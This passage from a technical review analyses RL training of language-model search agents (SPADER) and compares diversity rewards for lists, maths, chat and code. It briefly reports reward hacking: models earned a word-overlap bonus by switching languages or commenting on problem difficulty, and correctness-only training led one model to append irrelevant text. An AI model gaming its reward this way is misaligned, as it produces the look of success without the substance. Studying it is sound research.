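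The comparison includes untrained ReAct agents, models trained with PPO and GRPO on the final outcome, and R3-RAG and StepSearch, two earlier methods that score individual search steps. StepSearch is usually the strongest of these. Each table cell gives precision / recall / F1.

| Model and dataset | ReAct | GRPO | StepSearch | SPADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, QAMPARI | 0.419 / 0.173 / 0.218 | 0.423 / 0.182 / 0.226 | 0.429 / 0.304 / 0.317 | 0.474 / 0.312 / 0.343 |
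| Qwen3-8B, Mintaka | 0.384 / 0.466 / 0.404 | 0.528 / 0.497 / 0.504 | 0.585 / 0.562 / 0.565 | 0.625 / 0.626 / 0.611 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebQSP | 0.344 / 0.351 / 0.318 | 0.339 / 0.290 / 0.290 | 0.377 / 0.340 / 0.333 | 0.423 / 0.409 / 0.388 |
| Qwen3-8B, QUEST | 0.158 / 0.077 / 0.090 | 0.167 / 0.092 / 0.104 | 0.194 / 0.119 / 0.126 | 0.233 / 0.109 / 0.127 |
| Llama3.1-8B, QAMPARI | 0.388 / 0.202 / 0.241 | 0.233 / 0.180 / 0.187 | 0.418 / 0.258 / 0.304 | 0.458 / 0.340 / 0.348 |
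| Llama3.1-8B, Mintaka | 0.409 / 0.481 / 0.424 | 0.540 / 0.527 / 0.527 | 0.639 / 0.612 / 0.618 | 0.642 / 0.644 / 0.625 |
| Llama3.1-8B, WebQSP | 0.323 / 0.313 / 0.286 | 0.349 / 0.374 / 0.352 | 0.499 / 0.387 / 0.403 | 0.503 / 0.453 / 0.438 |
| Llama3.1-8B, QUEST | 0.151 / 0.070 / 0.082 | 0.104 / 0.052 / 0.059 | 0.181 / 0.104 / 0.124 | 0.194 / 0.126 / 0.131 |

SPADER has the highest F1 of these methods on every dataset with both models. Its lead over the best competitor ranges from 0.001 to 0.050 and is below 0.01 in three of the eight comparisons.

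The gains in recall are less convincing, particularly for Qwen3-8B. On the two datasets where coverage is hardest, QAMPARI and QUEST, its recall with SPADER was only 0.008 higher and 0.010 lower, respectively, than with StepSearch. SPADER's higher F1 on both came mostly from precision, which was 0.045 and 0.039 higher. The results for Llama3.1-8B are better evidence that SPADER improves coverage. Its recall on QAMPARI was 0.340 with SPADER, compared with 0.290 with R3-RAG, the best competitor on that measure.

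The largest percentage gains come from comparisons with a weak baseline. Shi and colleagues report that SPADER improved F1 on QAMPARI by 86% over GRPO with Llama3.1-8B. But GRPO training had lowered that model's F1 from 0.241, its score with ReAct and no training, to 0.187. The improvement over StepSearch is 14%.

The choice of training questions mattered about as much as the choice of method. Shi and colleagues also trained both models with SPADER on only 12,000 QAMPARI questions. F1 on QAMPARI rose from 0.343 to 0.378 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.348 to 0.394 for Llama3.1-8B. Both increases are slightly larger than SPADER's lead over StepSearch. The specialised Qwen3-8B did worse on the other datasets. Its F1 fell from 0.611 to 0.513 on Mintaka and from 0.388 to 0.321 on WebQSP, about the same as untrained ReAct.

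Shi and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. The three runs of a small search agent described in the previous section differed only in their random seeds, yet their accuracy varied by up to 5.4 percentage points. Those runs used another model and another measure, so they don't give a margin of error for SPADER, but they suggest that a lead of 0.026 in F1 from a single run is weak evidence and that a lead of 0.001 is no evidence. The consistency across datasets adds some support, but a model's results on all four datasets come from the same training run, so a lucky run could raise all four.

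### Removing parts of the reward

Shi and colleagues removed parts of SPADER one at a time and retrained Qwen3-8B to see which parts mattered. The cells again show precision / recall / F1.

| Dataset | Full SPADER | No step-wise comparison | No rarity bonus (β = 0) | No base reward (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 0.474 / 0.312 / 0.343 | 0.404 / 0.268 / 0.285 | 0.309 / 0.259 / 0.239 | 0.399 / 0.224 / 0.266 |
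| Mintaka | 0.625 / 0.626 / 0.611 | 0.591 / 0.566 / 0.569 | 0.344 / 0.505 / 0.373 | 0.340 / 0.425 / 0.364 |
| WebQSP | 0.423 / 0.409 / 0.388 | 0.380 / 0.343 / 0.336 | 0.250 / 0.341 / 0.256 | 0.345 / 0.414 / 0.359 |
| QUEST | 0.233 / 0.109 / 0.127 | 0.184 / 0.110 / 0.117 | 0.092 / 0.095 / 0.083 | 0.164 / 0.074 / 0.094 |

Removing any component lowered F1 on every dataset, and removing the step-wise comparison lowered it the least. If the version without that comparison is GRPO plus the search rewards, then the search rewards and the step-wise comparison contributed about equally on QAMPARI, where F1 rose from 0.226 with plain GRPO to 0.285 with the search rewards and 0.343 with both.

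Removing the rarity bonus did the most damage on three of the four datasets, and it lowered precision more than recall on all four. On QAMPARI, precision fell by 0.165 and recall by 0.053. On QUEST, precision fell by 0.141, more than half its value, and recall by 0.014. Shi and colleagues take the damage as a sign that the bonus prevents an early collapse onto frequent entities, but if that were its main effect, recall should have fallen more than precision.

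The averages suggest that the model trained without the bonus gave longer lists with more wrong names. For a single question, recall divided by precision equals the number of names given divided by the number of correct answers. Calculated from the averages, this ratio is only a rough guide, but it rose from 1.0 with the bonus to 1.5 without it on Mintaka, and from 0.5 to 1.0 on QUEST. The reason isn't clear, since the bonus applies to searching and the reward for the final list was F1 in both versions. Perhaps the model without the bonus retrieved less useful evidence and filled its lists with guesses.

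Alternatively, this training run may have gone badly for reasons unrelated to rarity. Its F1 was lower than untrained ReAct's on three of the four datasets and lower than PPO's on all four. PPO gave no reward for finding entities during the search, so a flat reward for correct finds appears to have been worse than none. The size of the search reward can't explain this, because full SPADER's is larger. Repeating the run would help separate a real effect of the bonus from a failed run.

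Shi and colleagues also varied β while keeping α at 1. The table also gives the reward for a name, before division by m, when only one of the 16 rollouts finds it and when all 16 do.

| β | One finder | 16 finders | QAMPARI F1 | Mintaka F1 | WebQSP F1 | QUEST F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.239 | 0.373 | 0.256 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.06 | 0.331 | 0.594 | 0.371 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.343 | 0.611 | 0.388 | 0.127 |
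| 8 | 9 | 1.50 | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.381 | 0.123 |

Nearly all of the improvement came between β = 0 and β = 1. On QAMPARI, that step accounted for 0.092 of the total gain of 0.104, and the three settings above zero were within 0.012 of each other. A slight preference for rarity may be enough, as the formula for the theoretical optimum suggests when the KL penalty is small, or the run at β = 0 may simply have failed. The sweep can't distinguish between these explanations because its β = 0 results are the same numbers as in the removal experiment. Shi and colleagues attribute the slight decline at β = 8 to the pursuit of rare but less useful entities, but a difference of 0.004 to 0.009 between single runs could be noise.

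Raising β strengthens the preference for rare names, but it also increases the total reward for searching, while the reward for the final list is still at most 1. The largest possible search reward rises from 1 at β = 0 to 9 at β = 8. Dividing by the standard deviation removes a change in the overall scale of the returns, but not a change in the balance between searching and answering. A better control would have no rarity bonus but a higher flat reward, with α chosen so that the average find received the same reward as in full SPADER. Shi and colleagues didn't vary α apart from setting it to zero. Without such a control, we can't tell from the sweep how much of the gain comes from rarity and how much from a larger reward for searching.

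Setting α to zero removes the base reward and makes the preference for rarity much stronger. A name with one finder then earns 16 times as much as a name with 16 finders (4 compared with 0.25), whereas in full SPADER it earns four times as much. Recall on QAMPARI fell to 0.224, the lowest of the four versions, and F1 on Mintaka fell to 0.364. Shi and colleagues conclude that novelty alone biases the model too far towards long-tail entities. On WebQSP, though, recall without the base reward was 0.414, slightly above full SPADER's 0.409.

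### How the trained agents searched

On average, the SPADER-trained Qwen3-8B used more search calls per correct entity than ReAct, PPO and R3-RAG, but fewer than GRPO, which used the most and had poor recall. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower numbers partly to early stopping. That is plausible, because the first few names are usually the easiest to find, and an agent that stops after one round never searches for the harder ones, which take more calls each. A low number of calls per entity can therefore reflect poor coverage as well as good queries.

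On QAMPARI, they also counted how many distinct correct entities the agents had found after each turn. GRPO and ReAct added little after the first turn, while StepSearch and SPADER kept finding more. SPADER was already ahead after the first turn, so part of its advantage comes from better opening queries rather than from continued searching. The count treats all correct entities alike, so it doesn't show whether the extra ones were long-tail answers.

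The SPADER-trained agent searched well on the Luzerne County question, making nine calls in three rounds. In the first round, it searched for municipalities in general and got results mostly about townships. In the second, it searched separately for cities, boroughs and townships, which brought up many new names, including Black Creek Township. In the third, it looked for a complete list. It then gave 42 names, with a precision of 0.33, a recall of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.24. These figures imply 14 matches with the answer key, compared with two for the untrained ReAct agent.

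The 14 matches probably understate how well the agent did. Shi and colleagues print 24 of the 42 names, and all 24 are municipalities in Luzerne County. Fourteen are townships and have "Township" in their names. The other ten are cities and boroughs, such as "Hazleton" and "Kingston", which the answer key lists as "Hazleton city" and "Kingston borough". The grader most likely accepted the townships and rejected the rest. The other two responses to this question fit this pattern, since each contains exactly two townships and has exactly two matches. If the grader did reject correct names this way, the agent's real precision was at least 24/42, or 0.57.

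The agent trained without the base reward made 34 calls on this question but gave only five names, for an F1 of 0.05. It began well, but after four rounds it kept rewording its queries and retrieving the same general text about the county. Shi and colleagues argue that without the base reward, the agent responded less to diminishing returns and so searched for too long. The search penalty did little to restrain it, since the total for all 34 calls was 0.34/75, or less than 0.005. The agent also left Newport Township and Huntington Township out of its answer, although its searches had found both. In training, it would still have earned the search reward for them. This single trace illustrates the behaviour but can't show that the missing base reward caused it.

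The full system fails on the question "Who served the country of Australia?" The answer key has 63 names, and those that Shi and colleagues print are mainly soldiers, such as Cecil Foott and Edmund Lind. The agent took the question to be about political leaders and searched for prime ministers and governors-general. It then tried state premiers and chief justices, and retrieved pages about the winners of an Australian football league. After nine calls it listed 37 people, including Edmund Barton and Kevin Rudd, and none matched the key. More searching could not help once the agent had settled on the wrong kind of person. Shi and colleagues treat this partly as a fault in the question, which is fair.

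Under the published equations, a question like this could also train the model to give up early. If all 16 rollouts misread it, they all earn nothing for finds or for the final list, and their returns differ only through the search cost. Suppose half of them search once with three queries and the other half search three times with three queries each. At the first step, the returns are about −0.0005 and −0.0013. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1, as large as those in a group where some rollouts succeed. The search cost is therefore negligible when rollouts find correct names, but when none do, as on the hardest questions, it alone determines the advantages, which favour the rollouts that searched less.

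### Exact matching and other limits

Shi and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. They tested SPADER on a fixed copy of Wikipedia, without the noise, delays and changing content of the live web. They used only four question-answering datasets and models with 8 billion parameters. Exact matching can also miss a correct entity when a passage uses a different form of its name.

They reply to the third point that missed matches mainly lower the search rewards rather than inflate them. They add that all the rollouts in a group go through the same matching, so they will often share the same misses, and shared misses have little effect on how the rollouts compare. The code that Shi and colleagues released also allows for aliases by storing each answer as a list of acceptable names, but the Luzerne grades suggest that these lists omit some common forms.

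The reply works for the base reward but not for the rarity bonus, because missed matches also lower the finder count. Suppose all 16 rollouts retrieve passages about Hazleton, one of the best-known places in the county, but only one retrieves a passage that mentions the "Hazleton City Council". If the key has only "Hazleton city", only that passage matches, so the trainer records one finder instead of 16 and that rollout earns 5 instead of 1.25. Matching errors can therefore raise rewards as well as lower them, and the inflated rewards go to names that are unusual in form, whether or not the places are obscure.

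Exact matching can also accept the wrong entity. Pennsylvania has several places called Butler Township and several called Hanover Township, and the Luzerne key includes one of each. A passage about a Butler Township in another county would count as a match. If few rollouts retrieved such a passage, it would also earn a large rarity bonus. A longer list of aliases would reduce missed matches but not false ones. Catching false matches requires checking what the passage says, and Shi and colleagues suggest using a language model for this in future work.

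## Other ways to measure rarity and difference

SPADER can count how many rollouts found a name because names are short and an answer key lists the correct ones. Proofs, programs and stories have no such key, and any two proofs, programs or stories are almost never identical word for word. A trainer who wants to reward a rare proof must therefore first decide which proofs count as the same. Researchers have tried sorting solutions into groups, measuring how improbable a text is under a model, comparing meanings, and comparing the text itself. Their experiments cover mathematics, puzzles, code and open-ended writing, but none involves searching for a list of answers.

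### Counting solutions that share a strategy

The measure most similar to the finder count comes from *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, Uniqueness-Aware RL, samples eight rollouts per problem. A larger language model from the same family then sorts them into clusters by overall approach, ignoring differences in notation, layout and length. For x² − 5x + 6 = 0, two solutions that use the quadratic formula go in the same cluster even if they set out the arithmetic differently, while a solution that factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0 goes in a separate cluster.

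The trainer works out the usual GRPO advantage A from correctness alone and then divides it by a power of the cluster size f:

weighted advantage = A / f^η

The exponent η lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is plain GRPO, and at 1 it has its strongest effect.

Suppose four of the eight rollouts solve the equation with the formula, one solves it by factoring, and three fail, each in a different way. Plain GRPO gives every correct rollout an advantage of +0.77 and every wrong one −1.29. With η = 1, the advantage of each formula solution drops to 0.19 while that of the factoring solution stays at 0.77, so the four formula solutions together count as much as the single factoring solution. With η = 0.5, each formula solution gets 0.39, so together they count twice as much as the factoring solution.

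The cluster size also includes failed attempts. If the three failures had also tried to factor the equation, the factoring cluster would have four members, and its one success would get 0.19, the same as a formula solution. A strategy that many rollouts try and few complete is therefore treated as common. SPADER's finder count avoids this because it includes only rollouts that retrieved the name. The three failures would also get −0.32 each instead of −1.29, because the method penalizes a mistake less when many rollouts share it.

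Hu and colleagues measure success mainly by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over all k up to some limit. With a limit of 64, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.131 on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning, 0.116 after plain GRPO and 0.160 with the cluster weights. On the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions, the three scores were 0.112, 0.112 and 0.138. With a limit of 256, plain GRPO lowered the score on these questions from 0.291 to 0.273, while training with the cluster weights left it at 0.291.

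A smaller test comes closer to measuring recall on a multi-answer question. For 20 AIME problems, Hu and colleagues collected human solutions, merged those that shared an idea, and counted how many of the resulting methods appeared among 32 samples from the model. The weighted model covered the same share as the original model on 16 problems and a larger share on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the original model found two. This is encouraging, but the original model had no reinforcement learning, so the test doesn't show that the weighted model covers more methods than one trained with plain GRPO.

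The judge groups solutions only by strategy. If two rollouts both search for lists of townships but return different townships, a judge that follows its instructions should put them in the same cluster. The judge can also put solutions in the wrong cluster.

### Improbability under a model

A language model assigns a probability to every text it writes, so a trainer can also use that probability to measure rarity without sorting anything. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) did this to encourage more varied proofs. Its "unlikeliness" reward ranks responses by their probability under the current policy, which is the model at that point in training, and gives more to the less probable ones.

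Two other groups have since used the unlikeliness reward as a baseline, with mixed results. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ordinary chat requests in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's responses differ in meaning, the model averaged 5.28 distinct responses before training, 2.08 after plain GRPO and 3.53 with the unlikeliness reward. On AlpacaEval, which measures quality by having another model compare responses, the win rate was slightly lower with the unlikeliness reward (45.6%) than with plain GRPO (48.7%).

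The second result is a clearer warning. In *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested the reward on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The share of distinct four-word sequences among ten responses rose from 0.32 with plain GRPO to 0.86, but the chance that at least one of the ten was correct fell from 87.9% to 80.4%. The extra variety in wording did not give the model more ways to reach the right answer.

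#### A moving reference and a frozen one

Ranking by the current policy means that the solutions earning a bonus can change during training. Suppose a problem has two good methods, and the model uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10%. A bonus for improbable solutions favours B, so B becomes more common. Once B passes 50%, the bonus switches to A. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue that this drift in the target weakens the push towards diversity as training goes on, and they set out to avoid it.

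Their alternative measures surprise under a frozen reference, a copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the trainer calculates the negative logarithm of the probability that the frozen copy gives it. A rollout's novelty score s is the average of its 100 largest values. The solutions run to about 25,000 tokens, most of them predictable, so an average over all of them would hardly differ between rollouts. The bonus is then

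0.1 × (s − mean of s) / (standard deviation of s)

The trainer computes the mean and standard deviation over the correct rollouts for the same problem and limits the ratio to between −2 and 2. Wrong rollouts get no bonus.

Suppose all eight rollouts are correct, six using method A with a score of 2 and two using method B with a score of 4. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each A solution loses 0.06 and each B solution gains 0.17. Later in training, two solutions use A and six use B. The frozen copy hasn't changed, so the scores are still 2 and 4. Each B solution now gains 0.06 and each A solution loses 0.17. The bonus still favours B, even though B is now the more common method.

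The stable target of a frozen reference helps protect a behaviour that training would otherwise suppress, which was the purpose here. It therefore doesn't balance two methods against each other, and if B takes over, nothing in the bonus brings A back. A list of answers needs balance, since a user wants both the county seat and the hamlet. Finder counts change with the model, as the current policy does, which is probably an advantage for lists.

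#### What the frozen reference achieved

Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo3, a 7-billion-parameter model, only on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. They fine-tuned it on worked puzzle solutions, then applied reinforcement learning with or without the bonus. Given 32 attempts per problem, the original model solved 16% of the 100 problems in OlymMATH-Hard at least once. This rose to 23% after fine-tuning, and then to 29% with ordinary reinforcement learning or 36% with the bonus. Accuracy on a single attempt hardly differed, at 2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it.

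The difference between 29 and 36 problems is weak evidence that the bonus helps. Both models solved 20 of the same problems, while 16 were solved only with the bonus and 9 only without it. If the bonus had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The checkpoint with the bonus was also the one with the best mathematics score in its run. On the easier version of the same benchmark, the model with the bonus scored 71%, compared with 73% for the model without it.

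The change in behaviour is clearer. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label passages of reasoning by function. On OlymMATH-Hard, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, hypotheses recovered to 1.2 and backtracking to 0.41. They suggest that this flexibility explains the additional problems solved, but it can't be the whole explanation, because only 3 of the 24 successful solutions to those 16 problems contained the patterns they looked for.

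The bonus also seems to have lowered accuracy on some of the training puzzles. Accuracy was 79.5% without the bonus and 46.0% with it on Bridges, and 57.0% without it and 47.0% with it on Undead. The model with the bonus did better on the other two puzzle types.

Any measure of this kind detects how unusual a text is, not how much it differs from the rest of its group. If every rollout contains the same rare idea, they all score as surprising under the frozen copy. An odd phrase can raise the score too, even when the idea is not new.

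### Distance in meaning

Comparing responses with each other is a more direct way to find repetition. Li and colleagues do this in DARLING with a learned equivalence classifier, a model that reads two responses and decides whether they say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other rollouts that differ from it. If its cluster has f members out of K, that share is

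(K − f) / (K − 1)

Their example is a request for a short joke about programming. Two of four responses make the same pun on "bug", so each of them differs from two of the other three and gets a diversity score of 2/3. The other two jokes get 1. The trainer then multiplies diversity by a quality score. A joke that shares the pun and has a quality of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.53, which is less than the 0.6 a unique joke gets with a quality of 0.6. A unique joke with a quality of zero gets no reward, so the multiplication acts as a gradual form of correctness gate.

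DARLING did well on both quality and diversity:

| Llama model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | distinct responses | 5.28 | 2.08 | 5.49 |
| | win rate | 31.9% | 48.7% | 55.2% |
| 70 billion parameters | distinct responses | 2.95 | 2.31 | 4.26 |
| | win rate | 44.6% | 73.3% | 80.4% |

Part of DARLING's gain in quality comes from leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Plain GRPO without that division reached a win rate of 52.6% with the smaller model, which leaves about 2.6 points for the diversity term. The same change raised plain GRPO's count of distinct responses only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the change alone, without the classifier, can't explain the gain in diversity.

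For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a second classifier on pairs of solutions that a large language model had labelled as equivalent or different. Across four competitions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with it solved an average of 26.9% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 23.4% for GRPO. The average share solved in at least one of 128 attempts rose from 53.4% to 61.0%.

A yes-or-no classifier handles partial overlap poorly. Suppose two rollouts each return ten municipalities and share nine of them. If the classifier calls the lists different, it treats them like two lists with nothing in common. If it calls them the same, it ignores the one new name, which may be the answer the trainer most wants.

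One of DARLING's own examples shows that responses can also count as different when they give the same answer for different reasons. Asked four times for a single shop that sells leather wallets, the original 70-billion-parameter model named Amazon every time. After DARLING training, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, with a new reason for the second Bellroy. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy responses meaningfully distinct, which is reasonable for advice, but in a list of answers the second is a repeat.

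#### The determinant of a similarity matrix

DQO, the method of Chen and colleagues, replaces the yes-or-no decision with a continuous measure. A separate model turns each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow in many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings should have arrows that point in similar directions. All arrows have length 1, so the similarity of two responses is their dot product, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at a right angle. DQO puts all the pairwise similarities in a matrix L and takes its determinant, which equals the squared volume of the box that the arrows span.

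For two responses with similarity c,

det L = 1 × 1 − c × c = 1 − c²

Identical responses have a determinant of 0, responses with a similarity of 0.9 have 0.19, and responses at right angles have 1. For three responses with similarities a, b and c, the formula becomes

det L = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

The third response shows how this differs from an average of pairwise distances, where distance is 1 minus similarity. Suppose the first two responses recommend very different cities and have a similarity of 0. The third can either repeat the first city or recommend a new one with a similarity of 0.6 to both.

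| Third response | Pairwise distances | Average distance | det L | det(L + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first city | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 6.00 |
| Names a city between the two | 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 6.56 |

The average distance is higher with the repeat, because the new city is fairly close to both of the others, while the repeat is as far as possible from the second. The determinant is higher with the new city, since three arrows span no volume when two are identical, however far away the third is.

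DQO's full objective adds the quality rewards to a weight times the logarithm of the determinant. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so a single repeated response would outweigh any quality reward. Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix (L + I). In the last column of the table, the new city still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin.

When Chen and colleagues reduced the size of this addition from 1 to 0.1 on Dolly, a set of general instructions, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

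Each response's share of the bonus is its marginal contribution, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the full group's determinant to the determinant without that response. In the example, the first two cities give det(L + I) = 4. The third response therefore earns ln(6.56/4) = 0.49 if it names the new city and ln(6/4) = 0.41 if it repeats the first. A response at right angles to both would earn 0.69. An exact repeat earns more than half that maximum, so the incentive to avoid repeating is fairly small.

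#### The city test

Chen and colleagues compared the two measures by training models to recommend a city for travel, with a short reason. They sampled each trained model 100 times:

| Training | Cities recommended |
|---|---|
| GRPO, quality only | Tokyo 97, New York 3 |
| Average pairwise distance | New Orleans 48, Asheville 37, Budapest 8, Barcelona 7 |
| Determinant | Budapest 45, Chiang Mai 22, New Orleans 19, Hanoi 7, and seven other cities once each |

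With average distance, two cities account for 85 of the 100 responses. With the determinant, the responses name 11 different cities. The determinant's advantage looks smaller when measured by the chance that two randomly chosen responses name the same city. Calculated from the counts, this is 94% for GRPO, 38% for average distance and 29% for the determinant. Most of the reduction came from having any diversity term at all, and the determinant mainly added cities that appear once.

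The test clearly shows the weakness of average distance, but it is a single toy task in which any real city is an acceptable answer. The embedding also covers both the city and the reason for choosing it, so two responses about Budapest can count as different if they give different reasons.

On GSM8K, the chance of getting at least one correct solution in ten attempts was 91.2% with DQO and 87.9% with GRPO. Accuracy on a single attempt was nearly the same, at 76.3% with DQO and 76.8% with GRPO. Chen and colleagues used a separate reward model to score quality in these experiments, because training on correctness alone led the model to add irrelevant text after a correct answer.

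Differences between embeddings don't show whether the differences between answers matter. Two neighbouring townships may have nearly identical embeddings although they are separate correct answers, while an incorrect answer, such as a town on another continent, would stand out much more.

### Overlap in wording or structure

The comparison that takes the least compute uses only the words in the responses. Li and colleagues tested a reward of this kind as an alternative to their classifier. It measures a response's diversity as the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other response to the same prompt, and the trainer again multiplies this by quality.

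For example, the responses "One city there is Hazleton", "One city there is Pittston" and "Hazleton is one city there" each contain two four-word sequences. The first two share the sequence "one city there is", so each has a diversity of 0.5. The third shares no four-word sequence with either, so its diversity is 1. The third response therefore scores highest even though it only rewords the first, and the only response that mentions Pittston scores half as much.

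The same pattern appeared on chat requests, where word overlap gave a win rate of 53.8%, close to DARLING's 55.2%, but only 3.59 distinct responses compared with DARLING's 5.49. In mathematics, it lowered single-attempt accuracy to 22.5%, from 23.4% with plain GRPO. Li and colleagues found that the model often earned the bonus by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

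Programs allow a better comparison because their structure is explicit. *Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) uses JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code. JPlag breaks programs into units such as loops and assignments and looks for matching sequences of them, so renaming variables or changing the layout has little effect. Two programs that differ mainly in variable names had a word overlap of only 0.45 but a JPlag similarity of 1.00. Two programs with different control structures had a higher word overlap, 0.56, but a lower JPlag similarity, 0.68. JPlag's ranking is the useful one because it rates the programs with different control structures as less similar.

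The diversity D of a group is 1 minus the average JPlag similarity over all pairs. The trainer adds a multiple of D to the reward for programs that pass their tests. As in DQO, each program gets credit for its marginal contribution:

diversity advantage = D(whole group) − D(group without this program)

Suppose a group has three programs. Two are identical, and the third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. The average similarity is 1.4/3, so D is 0.53. Without the third program, D would be 0, so that program's diversity advantage is +0.53. Without one of the duplicates, D would be 0.80, so each duplicate gets −0.27. The formula doesn't measure correctness, which a separate reward handles.

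Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three models on three sets of programming tasks and compared each trained model with its original version, making 2,745 comparisons per method. The table gives the average changes in pass@k (in percentage points) and in D.

| Training reward | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | Change in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +9.5 | +11.5 | +10.6 | −0.046 |
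| PKPO | +7.2 | +14.9 | +15.5 | +0.083 |
| Correctness and JPlag diversity | +16.4 | +19.7 | +17.3 | +0.298 |

PKPO is an existing method that rewards a program for making a set of attempts more likely to include a success. It has no diversity term, but D still rose. The JPlag reward did better at every number of attempts, including one, where extra variety might be expected to hurt. Despite the better average, accuracy on one attempt fell on 28.7% of tasks with the JPlag reward, compared with 13.5% with correctness only.

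D averages over pairs, so in principle it has the weakness that produced two cities in Chen and colleagues' test, but it doesn't seem to have caused the same outcome in practice. On MBPP, the programming benchmark used to test Multi-Answer RL, the JPlag reward brought Qwen3-8B's diversity to 0.927. Le Bronnec and colleagues sampled 200 programs per task, so a model that only alternated between two completely different programs would have scored about 0.50.

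JPlag compares how programs are written, not what they do. If one program finds the largest number in a list with a loop and another sorts the list and takes the last item, JPlag treats them as different although they always return the same result. This is useful when a trainer wants several independent chances to pass a test, but it would not help with a question that asks for several different results.

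### Which measures suit lists of names

Lists of short names need fewer of these approximations. With an answer key, the finder count N can replace the cluster size in any of the formulas above, and no judge has to decide what counts as a strategy. The formulas still differ in how quickly credit falls as more rollouts find a name. The table assumes 16 rollouts and sets credit to 1 for a name that only one rollout finds.

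| Finders N | SPADER, (1 + 4/N)/5 | 1/N^η with η = 0.5 | 1/N^η with η = 1 | DARLING, (16 − N)/15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

SPADER's formula is close to 1/N^η with η = 0.5. DARLING's formula gives almost the same credit to a name found by one rollout as to a name found by two. That could help, because N is noisy for hard names. But it gives no credit for a name that every rollout finds, so the county seat would get none. SPADER's results without its base reward suggest keeping some credit for common names. None of the experiments compared these curves on the same task, so the best shape is unknown.

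An equivalence classifier trained on place names could still help match answers, for example by treating "Hazleton" and "Hazleton city" as one place. To tell the several Butler Townships apart, it would also need the surrounding passage as input. The trainer could then count each answer's finders as before, and fewer answers would be wrongly counted as having only one.

Improbability under a model is harder to apply to search agents. Once an agent has read a passage that names Black Creek Township, the name becomes probable in its answer, however obscure the place is, because the agent can copy it. A frozen model could score each name from the question alone, before any search. This would measure the name's rarity under the model, though long or oddly spelled names would look rarer than they are. None of these studies tried this method.

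Embedding distance and word overlap suit long responses, where there is enough text to compare. For names, they mostly measure similarity in spelling and type. "Butler Township" and "Hanover Township" share half their words and probably have similar embeddings, but they are as different as any two answers on the list. JPlag applies only to code, but its marginal credit needs only a measure of overlap, which can be calculated exactly for lists of names. Two lists of ten names that share nine contain 11 distinct names in total, so their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

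## How group-relative training changes a diversity bonus

GRPO compares each rollout's reward, including any diversity bonus, with the group average. When the bonus depends on the other rollouts, as SPADER's does, this comparison changes what training maximises.

### Why subtracting the average is usually harmless

Training multiplies each rollout's advantage by the change to the model that would make that rollout more probable. These changes cancel on average if every rollout has the same advantage, because probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model answers with a single name, Wilkes-Barre 90% of the time and Black Creek Township 10% of the time. For each unit of advantage, sampling Wilkes-Barre raises Wilkes-Barre's internal score by 0.1, and sampling Black Creek Township lowers Wilkes-Barre's score by 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Subtracting the same number from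 every advantage therefore does not change the average update.

The average reward of a rollout's groupmates can be subtracted as a baseline without biasing the gradient, provided that their rewards don't depend on that rollout. GRPO's average also includes the rollout's own reward, but this only multiplies the advantage by (K − 1)/K, where K is the group size. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses a separate problem that arises when a small group's average is used to estimate the model's true success rate, even if rewards are only 0 or 1.

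With a rarity bonus, the groupmates' rewards depend on the rollout. Suppose one rollout has found Black Creek Township and a second finds it too. The finder count rises from 1 to 2, which halves the first rollout's bonus. This lowers the average reward of the second rollout's groupmates, so the second rollout's advantage rises. GRPO thus gives the second rollout extra credit for reducing the first one's bonus. A distance bonus causes the opposite error. A rollout that differs from all the others raises their bonuses as well as its own, and GRPO lowers its advantage for raising theirs.

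### The weight on other rollouts

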